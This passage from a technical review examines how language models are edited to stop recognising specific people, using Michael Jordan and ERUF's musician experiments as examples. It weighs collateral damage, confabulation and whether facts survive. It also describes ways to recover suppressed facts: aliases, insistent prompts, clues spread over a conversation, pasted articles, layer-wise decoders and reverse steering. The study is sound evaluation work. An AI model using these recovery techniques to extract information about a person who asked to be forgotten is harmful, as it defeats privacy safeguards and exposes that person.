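This pushes the two groups further apart. Hallucinations fell by 30 to 40 percent, and 640 training examples were enough to match standard methods that used 12,800. The model mostly kept answering questions about known names. On the Wikidata names that Ferrando and colleagues collected, wrongful refusals fell slightly, from 8.9 to 6.8 percent, but on PopQA, another set of questions about entities, accuracy on known questions fell from 91 to 85 percent.

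CASAL makes the model more likely to answer questions about a famous person like Jordan, because the model already answers most of them correctly and they therefore count as known. A developer could deliberately move his questions to the unknown group. The layer would then have to push the states for Jordan one way and the states for every other known player the other way, even though those states may be very similar. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

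### How training on one person reaches others

*LUNAR* edits a single matrix, so a small example can show how such an edit spreads. Suppose the state h entering the matrix is (1, 0) for Jordan and (0.8, 0.6) for LeBron James. Training has to add the full shift r for Jordan and nothing for James. The smallest solution adds r multiplied by u·h, with u = (1, −1.33). The product u·h is 1 for Jordan and 0 for James.

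The same rule also applies to people who were in neither training set. A third player with the state (0.9, 0.44) gets 31 percent of the shift. Someone at (0.98, 0.2), almost the same state as Jordan's, gets 71 percent. Real states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate people, but the training still protects only the people in the examples to keep and others whose states resemble theirs, with no guarantee for anyone else.

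Mahmood and colleagues report that ERUF also suppresses musicians related to the target. They give no figures for this, but another of their experiments provides some. To test whether the method can handle repeated requests, they first made Llama 3.1 8B forget Ariana Grande, Barack Obama, Beyoncé, Muhammad Ali and Stephen Hawking. They then measured how often the model named the next five people, before training it to forget them too.

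| Person not yet targeted | Named before any training | Named after the model had forgotten five others |
|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie | 83% | 33% |
| Gordon Ramsay | 83% | 50% |
| Kanye West | 83% | 67% |
| Steve Jobs | 67% | 50% |
| Taylor Swift | 83% | 83% |

The model named four of these five people less often, although none of them was a target. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six prompts per person, so Jolie's result may rest on three prompts. The paper's summary also gives near-zero naming rates for this group at the same stage, which doesn't match its per-person results. Still, the pattern is surprising, because the naming rate didn't fall for Swift, who has most in common with Grande and Beyoncé, and fell most for an actress and a chef. If this pattern holds up in a larger test, the damage isn't limited to people in the target's profession, and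 checking only a few of the target's close colleagues would miss it.

Suppression can also affect answers to unrelated questions. After ERUF, scores on six of eight general tests changed by about half a point or less. But BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 78.9 to 74.5 percent, and SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, fell from 59.9 to 56.0 percent. The researchers found small gains in a second round, where the model saw worked examples first, but that round left out BoolQ and SocialIQA.

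ERUF's training prompts may explain the BoolQ result. More than a third of them are requests to confirm or correct a claim about a musician, and the training rewards the model for declining. The model may have become somewhat reluctant to say yes or no in general. A developer could check this by training only on open questions and seeing whether the BoolQ score recovers.

### People who share a name

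The basketball player Michael Jordan shares his name with a prominent machine learning researcher, so a text search for the name finds both men. Edits based on the model's internal states may be able to separate them, since the model often can, but this depends on the word order.

In "the Berkeley professor Michael Jordan", the description comes before the name, so the vector at the name token can reflect which person is meant. In "Michael Jordan, the Berkeley professor", the description comes after the name. The model's state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so its state at the name is identical to its state in a question about the basketball player that begins the same way. An edit confined to the name token therefore can't distinguish the two people, whatever layer or gate it uses. An edit at later tokens could use the description, but those tokens are less specific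 to the name, and changing them risks affecting other parts of the conversation.

Yamashita and colleagues train on the name without context, so their method has no information to distinguish one Michael Jordan from another. Neither they nor Mahmood and colleagues report a test on people who share a target's name. A basic test would use matching questions about two Michael Jordans, with the clue to which one is meant placed before the name in half the questions and after it in the other half.

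The problem is worse when the lesser-known namesake wants to be forgotten. If a private citizen named Michael Jordan made the request, the recognition signal at his name would mostly reflect the basketball player, so suppressing it would hide facts about the player. The signal might barely reflect the private citizen's details.

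## Does the model then decline to answer or invent facts?

If an edit makes the model treat Michael Jordan as unknown, the model can reply in several ways when a user asks where he was born (Brooklyn, New York).

| Outcome | What the reply might contain |
|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | The model has no information about this player |
| Right answer | Brooklyn |
| Confusion with someone else | The birthplace of Michael Jordan the machine learning researcher |
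| Invention | Berlin |
| Broken text | Word fragments or stray symbols |

A developer who wants the model to forget Jordan hopes it will decline to answer. But a single reply can both decline and invent facts, for example by apologising for lacking information and then naming a city anyway.

A refusal can contain a false statement. Che and Li sorted the 316 refusals that strong steering produced on 400 questions about unknown names. The model expressed uncertainty in 116 of them, cited a lack of access or tools in 79, and simply declined in 16. In the other 105 it rejected the entity or the premise of the question, for example by denying that the entity exists. The names all belonged to real players, films, cities and songs, so any such denial was false. If the same pattern held for Jordan, up to a third of the refusals might deny that he exists.

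### Adding "unknown" or removing "known"

Raising the unknown signal and removing the known signal can lead to different replies. Two imaginary models that always give the highest-scoring reply can illustrate this. In both, the wording of a question about Jordan's sport gives every sport 4 points, and the known signal adds 4 more to basketball. In model A, refusing starts with 1 point, and the unknown signal adds 9. In model B, refusing starts with 6 points, and the known signal subtracts 5 from it.

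| Model and edit | Refusal | Basketball | Any other sport | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unedited | 1 | 8 | 4 | Basketball |
| A, unknown signal added | 10 | 8 | 4 | Refusal |
| A, known signal removed | 1 | 4 | 4 | A guess |
| B, unedited | 1 | 8 | 4 | Basketball |
| B, unknown signal added | 1 | 8 | 4 | Basketball |
| B, known signal removed | 6 | 4 | 4 | Refusal |

Adding the unknown signal to model A makes it refuse, even though the fact is still available. Removing the known signal from model A cuts off the fact, but the question still calls for a sport and nothing stops the model from guessing one. Removing the known signal from model B makes it refuse, because it declines unless it recognises the name.

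Real models only partly match models A and B. Gemma 2 2B resembles model A in that adding the unknown-entity latent makes it refuse more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku should resemble model B, but suppressing its "known answer" features for Jordan produced odd, hesitant words instead of a clear refusal.

Vicentino tested removing latents on known names in Qwen3.6-27B. Steering with the best single latent had not made the model's refusals match its knowledge any better, but ablating the 200 top-ranked latents, about 0.3 percent of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations from that of ablating 200 random latents. A Claude model graded the answers about known entities, and the last row here is the remainder.

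| Replies about known entities | Before | After ablating 200 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 62% | 77% |
| Right answer | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The "neither" group, which presumably contains the refusals, shrank, so the model seems to have declined no more often than before, and probably less often. Wrong answers rose by 15 points. At most 8 of those points can come from questions the model had previously answered correctly, so at least 7 must come from questions previously in the "neither" group. Vicentino calls the effect induced confabulation, and it resembles model A without its known signal. The edit would have looked like a success if it had been judged only by its difference from the random ablations.

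The starting accuracy of 8 percent is a serious weakness, however, because the model should have answered most questions about known entities correctly. The questions may have asked for more obscure facts than the ones behind the labels, the grader may have been too strict, or the reasoning model may have run out of space before reaching its answer. Whatever the cause, the model had few right answers to lose. The experiment shows that removing recognition latents can increase false answers about known entities, but it gives little idea of the effect on a fact the model almost always gets right, such as Jordan's sport.

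The result may also depend on which latents were ablated. If some of the 200 responded to unfamiliar names, ablating them would have weakened a trigger for refusal as well as the signal that a name is familiar. A developer who wants refusals should probably leave the latents for unfamiliar names alone or strengthen them.

### One question at thirteen strengths

To show how the reply changes with steering strength, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B for Leo Barnhorst's birthplace while steering it at strengths from 0 to 1,200. Barnhorst, a basketball player from Indianapolis, played in the NBA in the early 1950s, but he was unknown to the model.

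| Strength | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany | Invention |
| 100 | Germany | Invention |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information | Refusal |
| 400 | Could not find any information about him | Refusal |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player | Invention |
| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace | Refusal |
| 700 | A stray question mark, then a request for the correct spelling | Refusal, slightly broken |
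| 800 to 1,000 | Stray characters, then a soccer player called Leo Barnhart | Changed name and invention, slightly broken |
| 1,100 | An instruction to associate Leo Barnhart with baseball | Changed name and invention |
| 1,200 | A word fragment, then no access to real-time information | Refusal, slightly broken |

The model already invents a birthplace for Barnhorst without any edit. An edit that made it treat Jordan exactly like Barnhorst could therefore still produce a false birthplace. To get a refusal, the researchers had to make Barnhorst look even more unknown to the model.

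The refusals also required pushing the latent beyond its natural range. All the refusals in the series came at strengths above 100, and a strength of 100 would already raise the latent's typical reading for an unknown name to about 33, slightly above the highest that Che and Li found on any unedited question.

Refusals did not increase steadily with steering strength. The reply about a soccer player came at a strength of 500, between two strengths that produced refusals and within the range of 400 to 550 the researchers chose for their main experiment. That reply doesn't name a birthplace, so a grader looking only for a birthplace would miss its false claim. From 800 upward, the model also changed the player's name, which suggests that steering this strong damages the information about the name. With a famous person, the same damage could make the model talk about somebody else.

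Che and Li found similar reversals beyond the single question about one unknown player, in a set of 400 questions about unknown names. When they raised the unknown-entity latent from its natural target to the high target, 58 answers turned into refusals and 16 refusals turned into answers. The model always output the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the reversals. In their separate test of the original steering method, the model declined 132 questions without steering but answered 13 of them with it. A developer who finds a strength that works on one question therefore can't assume that a higher one will be safer.

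### Inventions built on real associations

An invented answer about Jordan could be a random guess, or it could draw on things the model still associates with him. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, though without suppressing recognition of anyone. In one of their examples, a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu. The answer is wrong but not random, because Obama's name and the city often appear together in training text. The researchers also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a correct answer based on the same association. He taught there but studied elsewhere, so their mistake shows how plausible such errors can be.

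The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished sentences about real subjects from Wikidata, some popular and some obscure. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning it depended strongly on the name. They called the rest unassociated.

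| Llama 3 8B | All subjects | Most popular subjects | Least popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (29%) | 52% | 5% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 (11%) | 14% | 1% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 (60%) | 34% | 94% |

Associated errors make up 16 percent of all wrong answers but 29 percent of those about the most popular subjects, which are most like Jordan. The true share may be higher because the threshold is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must therefore fall below it, even though they presumably depend on the name.

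Inside the model, associated errors look much like correct recall. The vectors at the name are about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors are about 5 percent shorter in the middle layers. Detectors using Llama's internal states identified unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated ones with only 0.48 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. Some of the similarity follows from the method, because Cheang and colleagues defined the groups by attention to the name. But they found the same pattern when they disturbed the vectors at the name and at the last position, which they had not used for the labelling.

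If suppression cuts off only some of what the model has gathered about Jordan, the model may lose the details of his birth but keep his link with Chicago, and could then give Chicago as his birthplace. That answer would be wrong but would still rely on information about him, so a drop in correct answers is not enough to show that the model has forgotten him. A detector would probably miss the error too. Claude may have made the same kind of error without any suppression when it wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his field.

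Further training may not easily fix such errors. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse instead of hallucinating, while keeping its correct answers, and it learned to refuse in 82 percent of unassociated cases but only 33 percent of associated ones. A developer who suppressed a model's recognition of a celebrity and then trained it to stop inventing facts could expect the most plausible inventions to be the hardest to remove.

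Another option is to steer the model away from inventing facts. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions linked to making up facts about unknown entities, and changed that behaviour by steering along them. This might help with blind guesses about a suppressed person. But directions found on unknown entities might not affect errors that draw on real associations, because those errors closely resemble correct recall.

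### What decides the outcome

An edit that only makes a known name seem unfamiliar can't be expected to produce more refusals than the model gives for names it doesn't know. If an edit made known names behave exactly like the unknown names in Che and Li's matched pairs, Gemma would still fail to decline in 42 percent of cases and Llama in 25 percent. Most of those replies would probably be invented. Other small models range from usually inventing an answer to always refusing, so the same perfect edit could have opposite results in different models. A developer who wants more refusals than the model gives by default has to add something else, such as refusal training or stronger steering.

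Chat training matters because little in a base model's training teaches it to decline. An informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B gives a small illustration. The experimenter took 4,697 features that were active on a sentence about Jordan's sport but not on the same sentence about the unknown Michael Batkin, and boosted them on Batkin's sentence. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent, making it the most likely next word. At five times the original strength, it fell to 1.6 percent, and the most likely word was "course". The most likely word was not the start of a refusal at any strength tested.

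The method is too crude to support a stronger conclusion. The boosted features probably included some for basketball itself, so the boost strengthened the fact along with recognition of the name. Removing the same features from the sentence about Jordan did about as much damage as removing an equal number of random features.

In Che and Li's experiments, steering only the name token added far fewer refusals than steering the closing tokens as well, so the model is probably more likely to invent facts when only the name is edited.

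The form of the question also matters. Yamashita and colleagues tested their edited models on famous people with both direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They scored the models by the percentage of replies that contained the right answer.

| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Fill-in-the-blank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 → 37.9 | 80.7 → 46.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.4 → 48.2 | 84.6 → 60.4 |

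Both models kept more correct answers on fill-in-the-blank sentences than on questions. The sentences come from passages about the person, so the surrounding words may help the model find the answer. A question also leaves the model more room to decline than a blank that calls for a word. When a question has few possible answers, a model that can no longer recall Jordan's sport may also guess basketball correctly.

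### Scoring refusals, right answers and false claims separately

Most studies of suppression measure only part of what users would see. Ferrando and colleagues count refusals. Yamashita and colleagues check whether a reply contains the right answer, so they count refusals, invented answers and nonsense alike as forgetting. On direct questions about famous people, their method removed the right answer from Llama's replies in about 42 more cases out of 100. Llama's fluency on general instructions fell only from 724.7 to 710.4, so nonsense probably isn't the main reason for the missing answers. That leaves refusals and false answers, which have very different consequences for the person.

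Che and Li separate refusals from substantive answers. But they told their grader to ignore whether an answer was correct, so correct and invented answers receive the same label.

A better test would give each reply several yes-or-no labels. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) does this to check models after unlearning. Its labels include whether a reply mentions the target, reveals information specific to the target, or refuses, and more than one can apply. For suppressed recognition, the labels should record whether the reply declines, answers correctly, makes a false claim about the person, describes somebody else, or is unreadable.

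The next table uses invented results to show what information is lost with fewer labels. Each edit is tested on 100 questions about famous people that the original model answered correctly.

| Edit | Declines | Gives the right answer | Makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| R | 85 | 10 | 60 |

All three edits would score the same on an accuracy test. Counting refusals would reveal the problem with Q but not the one with R, because many of R's refusals also contain a false claim, such as that the person doesn't exist. Only P does roughly what the developer wants. False claims need their own column partly because a false statement about a real person can create a legal problem that declining to answer would not.

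The test should use only people and facts that the unedited model gets right in several wordings, to avoid a starting accuracy like the one in Vicentino's study. It should cover a range of edit strengths and edit the name token both alone and together with the closing tokens. Questions about unknown names, run without edits, would provide a baseline for how the model would treat someone it had really forgotten. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

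The same baseline can help separate blind guesses from associated inventions. For a particular false answer, the developer can calculate

excess = share of replies giving that answer for the suppressed person − share giving it for unknown people of the same kind.

If the edited model gives Chicago as Jordan's birthplace in 40 percent of replies, but for only 5 percent of unknown basketball players, the 35-point excess means it is probably still using information about Jordan. An excess near zero would suggest a guess that the model would make about any player.

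A list of correct answers is not enough for grading false claims, because a reply can avoid the question and still get the person's profession wrong, as Gemma did with Barnhorst. The grader needs the whole reply and a reliable description of the person. Che and Li limited replies to 32 tokens in their matched-pair experiments, which is usually enough to spot a refusal but could cut off invented facts that follow it. People should also check a sample of the grades. In Che and Li's check, two human annotators agreed on 89 percent of the six-way labels for 574 replies, so a difference of a few points between two edits could come from the grading alone.

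## Are the facts about the person still in the model?

A model that declines to say where Michael Jordan was born may have lost the fact, or it may still hold it without using it. The reply alone doesn't show which. For edits made while the model runs, much of the answer follows from the order of the layers, before any experiment.

### What an edit in the middle layers can't reach

Suppose the edit adds αd to the residual stream at Jordan's name token, at the output of layer 15. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the edited vector is

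x′ = x(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(15) + m(15)] + αd,

where x(0) is the token's starting vector. Everything before αd is the same as in the unedited model. Layers 1 to 15 have already done their work at that token, and the edit can't reach back to change it. The weights also stay the same, so the model gathers the same facts again the next time someone mentions Jordan.

Llama 3.1 8B gathers much of its information about a person early, by layer 5 on average in Hochman and colleagues' tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked more closely at how a model recalls one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used athletes whose sport the model could already name, and for two-token names they narrowed the recall down to MLP layers 2 to 6.

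Some information about a subject is already in the starting vectors of its name's tokens, before any layer has run. Geva and colleagues looked at the 50 words that scored highest for each of these vectors. For the most informative token in a name, about 19 percent of those words in GPT-2 and about 29 percent in GPT-J were related to the subject.

The argument has limits, however. In both models, the share of related words at the name token kept rising in later layers, so an edit in the middle layers could disturb what the later ones would have added. An edit at layer 2 would change the input to the lookup. The argument also doesn't cover edits trained into the weights. Yamashita and colleagues' training can change the early layers that gather the facts, and so can the adapter in ERUF, Mahmood and colleagues' method for weakening a person signature. Researchers using these methods need to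 measure how much of the information about the person remains.

### What steering leaves at the name token

In an unedited model, the facts are still readable at the name token after the layers where recognition edits are made. Gemma 2 2B's two entity latents are in layers 13 and 15, while the attention heads that promote "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard are in layers 18 and 20. Ferrando and colleagues found that the same heads promote "Germany" and "Westfalen" for the German town of Detmold, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic". Some of the promoted tokens are noise, such as "Niagara" for Leonard.

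Those readings come from known names without any steering, so they don't show that the facts survive an edit. But simple algebra shows that steering can't erase them at the point where it acts. If a fact lies along a direction f, steering changes its reading from f·x to

f·(x + αd) = f·x + α(f·d).

The shift, α(f·d), is the same for every name. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Jordan's vector (3, 4) has a reading of 5 along f = (0.6, 0.8), and another player's vector (3, −1) has a reading of 1. Steering with α = −10 lowers both readings by 6, to −1 and −5. Later layers may process both incorrectly, but the gap is still 4, so a probe that adjusts for the shift can distinguish the players as well as before. Ablation removes slightly more information because it also erases any difference between the players along d, which is one number out of thousands.

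Later layers can't adjust in this way, and they also rescale the residual stream before using it. If steering adds a vector twice as long as the original and at right angles to it, the sum is about 2.2 times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks the original vector's contribution to about 45 percent of its former size. Steering also reduces attention to the name. Strong steering can therefore weaken a fact's effect on the answer while leaving the fact readable at the name token. The rare-alias test from Che and Li is consistent with this, since the information that helped the model answer was in the full state at that token and not in the known-entity latent.

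### How to test a suppressed model

A developer could check for surviving facts by training a probe to predict a player's team or occupation from the model's activations at the name token, in a layer after the edited one. The training data should include many known players but not the people to be suppressed, because the probe could otherwise memorise their teams instead of detecting them in the activations. The developer would then test the probe on the suppressed people, with and without the edit, and on real players unknown to the model. The unknown players provide a baseline, since a probe can guess some attributes from the spelling of a name.

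Suppose the probe names the right team for 80 percent of the known players before the edit and for 15 percent of the unknown players. If it still scores 78 percent on the known players after the edit, the facts are still there but hidden. If it scores 40 percent, they are weaker, and if it scores 15 percent, this probe can no longer find them at that token. The developer should also retrain the probe on edited vectors, because an edit that only shifts the vectors can make the original probe fail. No published study seems to have run this test on people whose recognition signal had been suppressed.

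The closest precedent for testing this is a study of edits trained into a model's weights. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) took a model that had been through unlearning and trained a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output step and learned to write answers directly from that layer's internal states. They trained the decoders on 80 percent of the questions about the forgotten material and tested them on the other 20 percent.

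The comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish in 2005. When asked for the year, a Llama 2 model trained with NPO, a method that makes unwanted answers less likely, answered 2004. The decoder at layer 28 still produced 2005. These are real people, but the researchers had taught the model the news stories shortly before trying to remove them. They found similar leaks for 20 invented authors, where almost every method left more information in the hidden layers than in the replies.

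The training and test questions covered the same 20 invented authors, so the decoder could have learned something about an author from one question and used it on another. Running the same decoder on a model that wasn't trained on these authors would show how much this matters.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model can hide a fact completely. Suppose one coordinate of the final vector is 1 for people born in Brooklyn and 0 for everyone else. If raising it by 1 adds the same amount to the score of every word in the vocabulary, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences between scores. The output then contains nothing about the birthplace, but anyone who reads the coordinate can learn it. More generally, their bound is

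information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ).

Here μ is the average position along the hidden direction for each possible fact, and ε measures how unevenly the direction changes the word scores. In the Brooklyn example ε is 0. The amount of information in the internal state depends on μ but not on ε, so training can keep the fact from affecting the output without changing the internal state. The proof shows only that this is possible and doesn't establish that it happens in any particular model.

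The type of probe also matters. RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal states, seemed to remove more knowledge than NPO on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where the RMU model got 31.2 percent correct and the NPO model 42.5. But when the decoders wrote free answers, they recovered much more from the RMU model. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by ranking a few options wrongly at one position. A probe that chooses between four teams could therefore miss facts about Jordan that a free-form decoder would find.

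*TULIP* describes a test that uses no trained decoder, so a decoder can't have supplied the answer. The test copies one hidden state from a model that knows a fact into a model that never learned it. If the second model then gives the answer, the copied state must have contained it. In the experiments, the answer had already formed by an intermediate layer, and later layers mostly read it out. *TULIP* concludes that unlearning should disrupt the step that forms the answer. Suppressing recognition in the middle layers probably affects the readout more than that step.

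A user without access to the internal states can ask the same question again. On questions about the news stories, NPO lowered the model's score for ordinary replies from 63.7 to 41.3. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each question, the leakage score across all of them was 90.9, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. A developer who checks only one reply per question would see less than half of that leakage.

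### How much ERUF's model gives away

Mahmood and colleagues ran the broadest recovery tests on well-known people, using 1,474 prompts about the 11 musicians that ERUF had made Llama 3.1 8B forget. The version of ERUF they tested contrasts each musician mainly with other real people instead of random noise, so its signatures should be more specific.

A reply counted as a recovery if it named the musician, if it contained at least 15 percent of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave associated words an average probability of at least 2 percent in the first eight steps. The last column shows how much of the original recovery rate was left.

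| Prompt | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% | 17% |
| Alias or shortened name | 88.9% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Description without the name | 69.7% | 21.3% | 30% |
| Quiz clue, such as a song or collaborator | 79.0% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Indirect clue, with the answer in another language | 84.5% | 32.8% | 39% |
| Insistent instructions to answer | 69.7% | 34.1% | 49% |
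| Masked name with context | 40.0% | 21.7% | 54% |
| Clues spread over a conversation | 41.9% | 23.5% | 56% |
| Clue inside a question about someone else | 39.8% | 5.0% | 13% |
| All prompts | 63.9% | 20.2% | 32% |

ERUF looks more effective on direct requests than on most other prompts. After ERUF, the model named the musician in 1.4 percent of its replies to direct requests, but in about a quarter of its replies to insistent instructions. Masked names and clues spread over a conversation have lower rates in the "after" column than insistent instructions, but only because the original model also did poorly on them. ERUF reduced the success rate of these prompts by less than half.

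Counting names alone would have hidden a large difference between methods. ReGLU's model named the target in 9.6 percent of replies, and ERUF's did in 9.5 percent. But under the full rule, ReGLU's recovery rate was 72.1 percent, higher than before unlearning.

Under the full rule, a refusal that repeats "T. Swift" from the prompt counts as a recovery. A reply that gives her birthplace without her name may not count if it contains too few keywords. The rule also doesn't check whether the facts in a reply are correct.

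A smaller check used other researchers' questions from RWKU, which covers four of the musicians: Ariana Grande, Beyoncé, Kanye West and Taylor Swift. The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the replies.

| RWKU questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Direct questions | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Questions designed to get around unlearning | 0.54 | 0.28 |

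Fill-in-the-blank scores fell for all four people, but Swift's fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. The model's average loss on text about the four rose from 1.97 to 2.13, so it gave each token about 15 percent less probability on average. It could still predict the text nearly as well as before. Much of that text is ordinary English, which the model could predict without knowing about the people, but the loss would probably have risen more if the model had lost everything about Swift.

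Mahmood and colleagues ran all their entity experiments on models compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the results may not hold at full precision.

### Clean replies, active associations

A model can also assign higher probability to words about a person without printing the person's name. Mahmood and colleagues measure this with EL10, the ratio they also used to compare ERUF's training terms. EL10 is the probability of target words in the first ten steps of a reply after training, divided by their probability before training. The target words are up to ten keywords, with pieces of the person's name added if there are too few. As long as the model rarely names the target, they treat a ratio below 1 as a weakened representation and one above 1 as obfuscation.

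| Model after ERUF | Prompts on which it named the target | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek 8B (reasoning) | 0% | 6.19 |
| Qwen 8B (reasoning) | 3.3% | 11.03 |
| Qwen 14B (reasoning) | 0.5% | 0.04 |

Replies from Llama 3B and the two 8B reasoning models appear to contain no facts about the musicians, but words associated with the musicians became 3 to 11 times as likely. This can happen because a model outputs only one token at each step. If a word's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, EL10 is 10, but the word will still hardly ever appear.

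Mahmood and colleagues link the problem in reasoning models to size, since the 14B and 32B Qwen models passed. Size can't explain everything, because Mistral 3B passed and Llama 3B didn't. Reasoning models may also begin by restating the question, which would put keywords about the musician in the first ten steps even if the model recalled nothing.

EL10 is indirect evidence of what is inside a model. It uses output probabilities, so it can be low when a fact is present at the name token but never reaches the output. ERUF's training also penalises the name's tokens directly, and EL10 can include those tokens. A high value can be misleading too, since in one run an EL10 of 10.4 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.00013.

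The measure is also unstable. With ERUF's standard gate, EL10 averaged 0.06 over two runs, but with a gate that opened slightly earlier and more abruptly, it averaged 9.8. The published ratios also changed between an earlier version of the paper and the current one, from 0.275 to 1.275 for training without the name-token penalty and from 0.098 to 1.098 for training without the factual penalty. The current figures put both runs on the obfuscation side of the line.

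Muhammad Ali's results show that EL10 can be hard to interpret. After the first round of the repeated-request experiment, the model never named him, but words associated with him were about five times as likely as before. Those words became extremely unlikely after a second round, even though it targeted five other people. A low EL10 may therefore partly mean that the model has become less likely to talk about celebrities in general.

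### Questions that never name the person

The clue "Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady" can lead a model to Eminem without containing his name, so an edit at his name token has nothing to act on. The same is true of the question about the Bulls' number 23. The model gathers information at "Detroit", "rapper" and "Slim Shady", where the recognition signals belong to other known names. It then works from the facts to the person, the reverse of the route the edit blocks.

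A text search would find "Eminem" only after the model had written it. By then the reply would already have identified him, and the edit could affect only the text that followed. Adding "Slim Shady" to the search would solve this for clues that use that name, but not for clues that use a song title or a record label.

ERUF can do better here because its training covers whole prompts and changes the weights. In a separate set of 750 prompts, some replaced the musician's name with aliases, descriptions or clues. The model named the musician in 31.1 percent of its replies to those prompts before ERUF and 7.0 percent after. This was harder to suppress when the prompt only described the musician. In the main recovery test, the rate for such prompts fell from 18.8 to 9.7 percent.

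Facts about a famous person are connected to many other facts in the model, such as those about teams, films and colleagues. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that these connections help predict which facts will resurface after unlearning. Predictions made before unlearning ranked facts correctly up to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But whether connected facts were more or less likely to return depended on the unlearning method, so a developer can't assume that Jordan's best-connected facts will be the hardest to suppress.

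### Hidden facts and weakened facts

There is strong evidence that run-time edits only hide facts, even without a probe study on famous people. The weights don't change, the early layers still gather the facts, and plain steering preserves the differences between names at the token it edits. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) restored answers that clamping SAE features had suppressed, even though those features stayed suppressed. Evidence from the layer decoders also suggests that NPO and similar training methods hide facts, but it comes from tests on invented authors and recently taught news.

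ERUF's results fit weakening better. Recovery fell for every type of prompt, including those without the person's name, which a filter on the name alone would not have caused. Internal measurements show the weakening was partial. Before training, the average gap between prompts about a musician and other prompts along the musician's signature was about 0.82 standard deviations. In two runs with the standard gate, it fell to 0.60 and 0.67, so roughly three-quarters of the separation remained.

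Internal states on prompts about the musicians also turned by about 17 degrees, compared with 7 degrees on harmless prompts. This shows the change was targeted, but a state can turn without losing information. Mahmood and colleagues did not train a decoder on ERUF's internal states, so some facts that its model no longer produces may be hidden as well.

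## How easily can the suppression be undone?

If the facts about Michael Jordan are still in the model, someone may be able to recover them by removing the edit or training the model further. How hard this is depends on whether that person has an account with a hosted chat service, runs the service, or has a copy of the weights.

### Users, operators and holders of the weights

A user of a hosted model can't remove a run-time edit, because the extra code runs on the operator's machines. But the user can paste in an article about Jordan. If the article says he was born in Brooklyn, the model can read the answer from tokens that an edit to his name doesn't change. The user would then get the answer, though the reply wouldn't show that the model had kept the fact.

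Some operators also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The operator keeps the weights, so it can repair the suppression afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested such a repair on hazardous biology, not on people. None of the unlearning methods it tried withstood fine-tuning, but adding the unlearning update to the fine-tuned model lowered the model's biology scores again, even when the fine-tuning had used the removed material. An operator who suppresses a person at run time could leave the edit on, but would have to check that it still worked, because fine-tuning might shift the recognition direction.

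The operator can switch off a run-time edit at any time, or lose it by accident when moving the model to new software. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the code that applies the edit.

### Undoing each kind of edit

In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering moved Jordan's vector from (3, 4) to (−7, 4). Adding 10d at the same point restores (3, 4) exactly. Ablation gives (0, 4), which could also have come from (9, 4), so nobody can work out the original vector from the edited one. This loss hardly matters for a run-time edit, because the operator can run the model again without the edit.

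Suppression is harder to undo when the edit is in the weights. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns the rows (2, 5) and (7, 5) into the same row, (0, 5), and the edited weights no longer contain the values that distinguished them. Recovering those values requires a saved copy of the original weights. Further training may also restore the original behaviour, either by building a new component along the removed direction or by giving the model another way to retrieve the facts.

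An adapter like ERUF's adds a matrix product BA to a weight matrix W. If BA is stored in a separate file, removing it restores W. If the developer merges the adapter and releases only the sum W + BA, the recipient needs BA or the original W to undo the change. Merging gives little protection for Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in most of ERUF's tests, because anyone can download the original weights.

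### Steering a model out of refusing

Someone with the weights can also steer in the opposite direction. Brzezinka tested this on Gemma-4-12B, with questions in Polish about three groups of 42 athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model refuse to identify any of the well-known athletes, while steering towards "familiar" removed all refusals.

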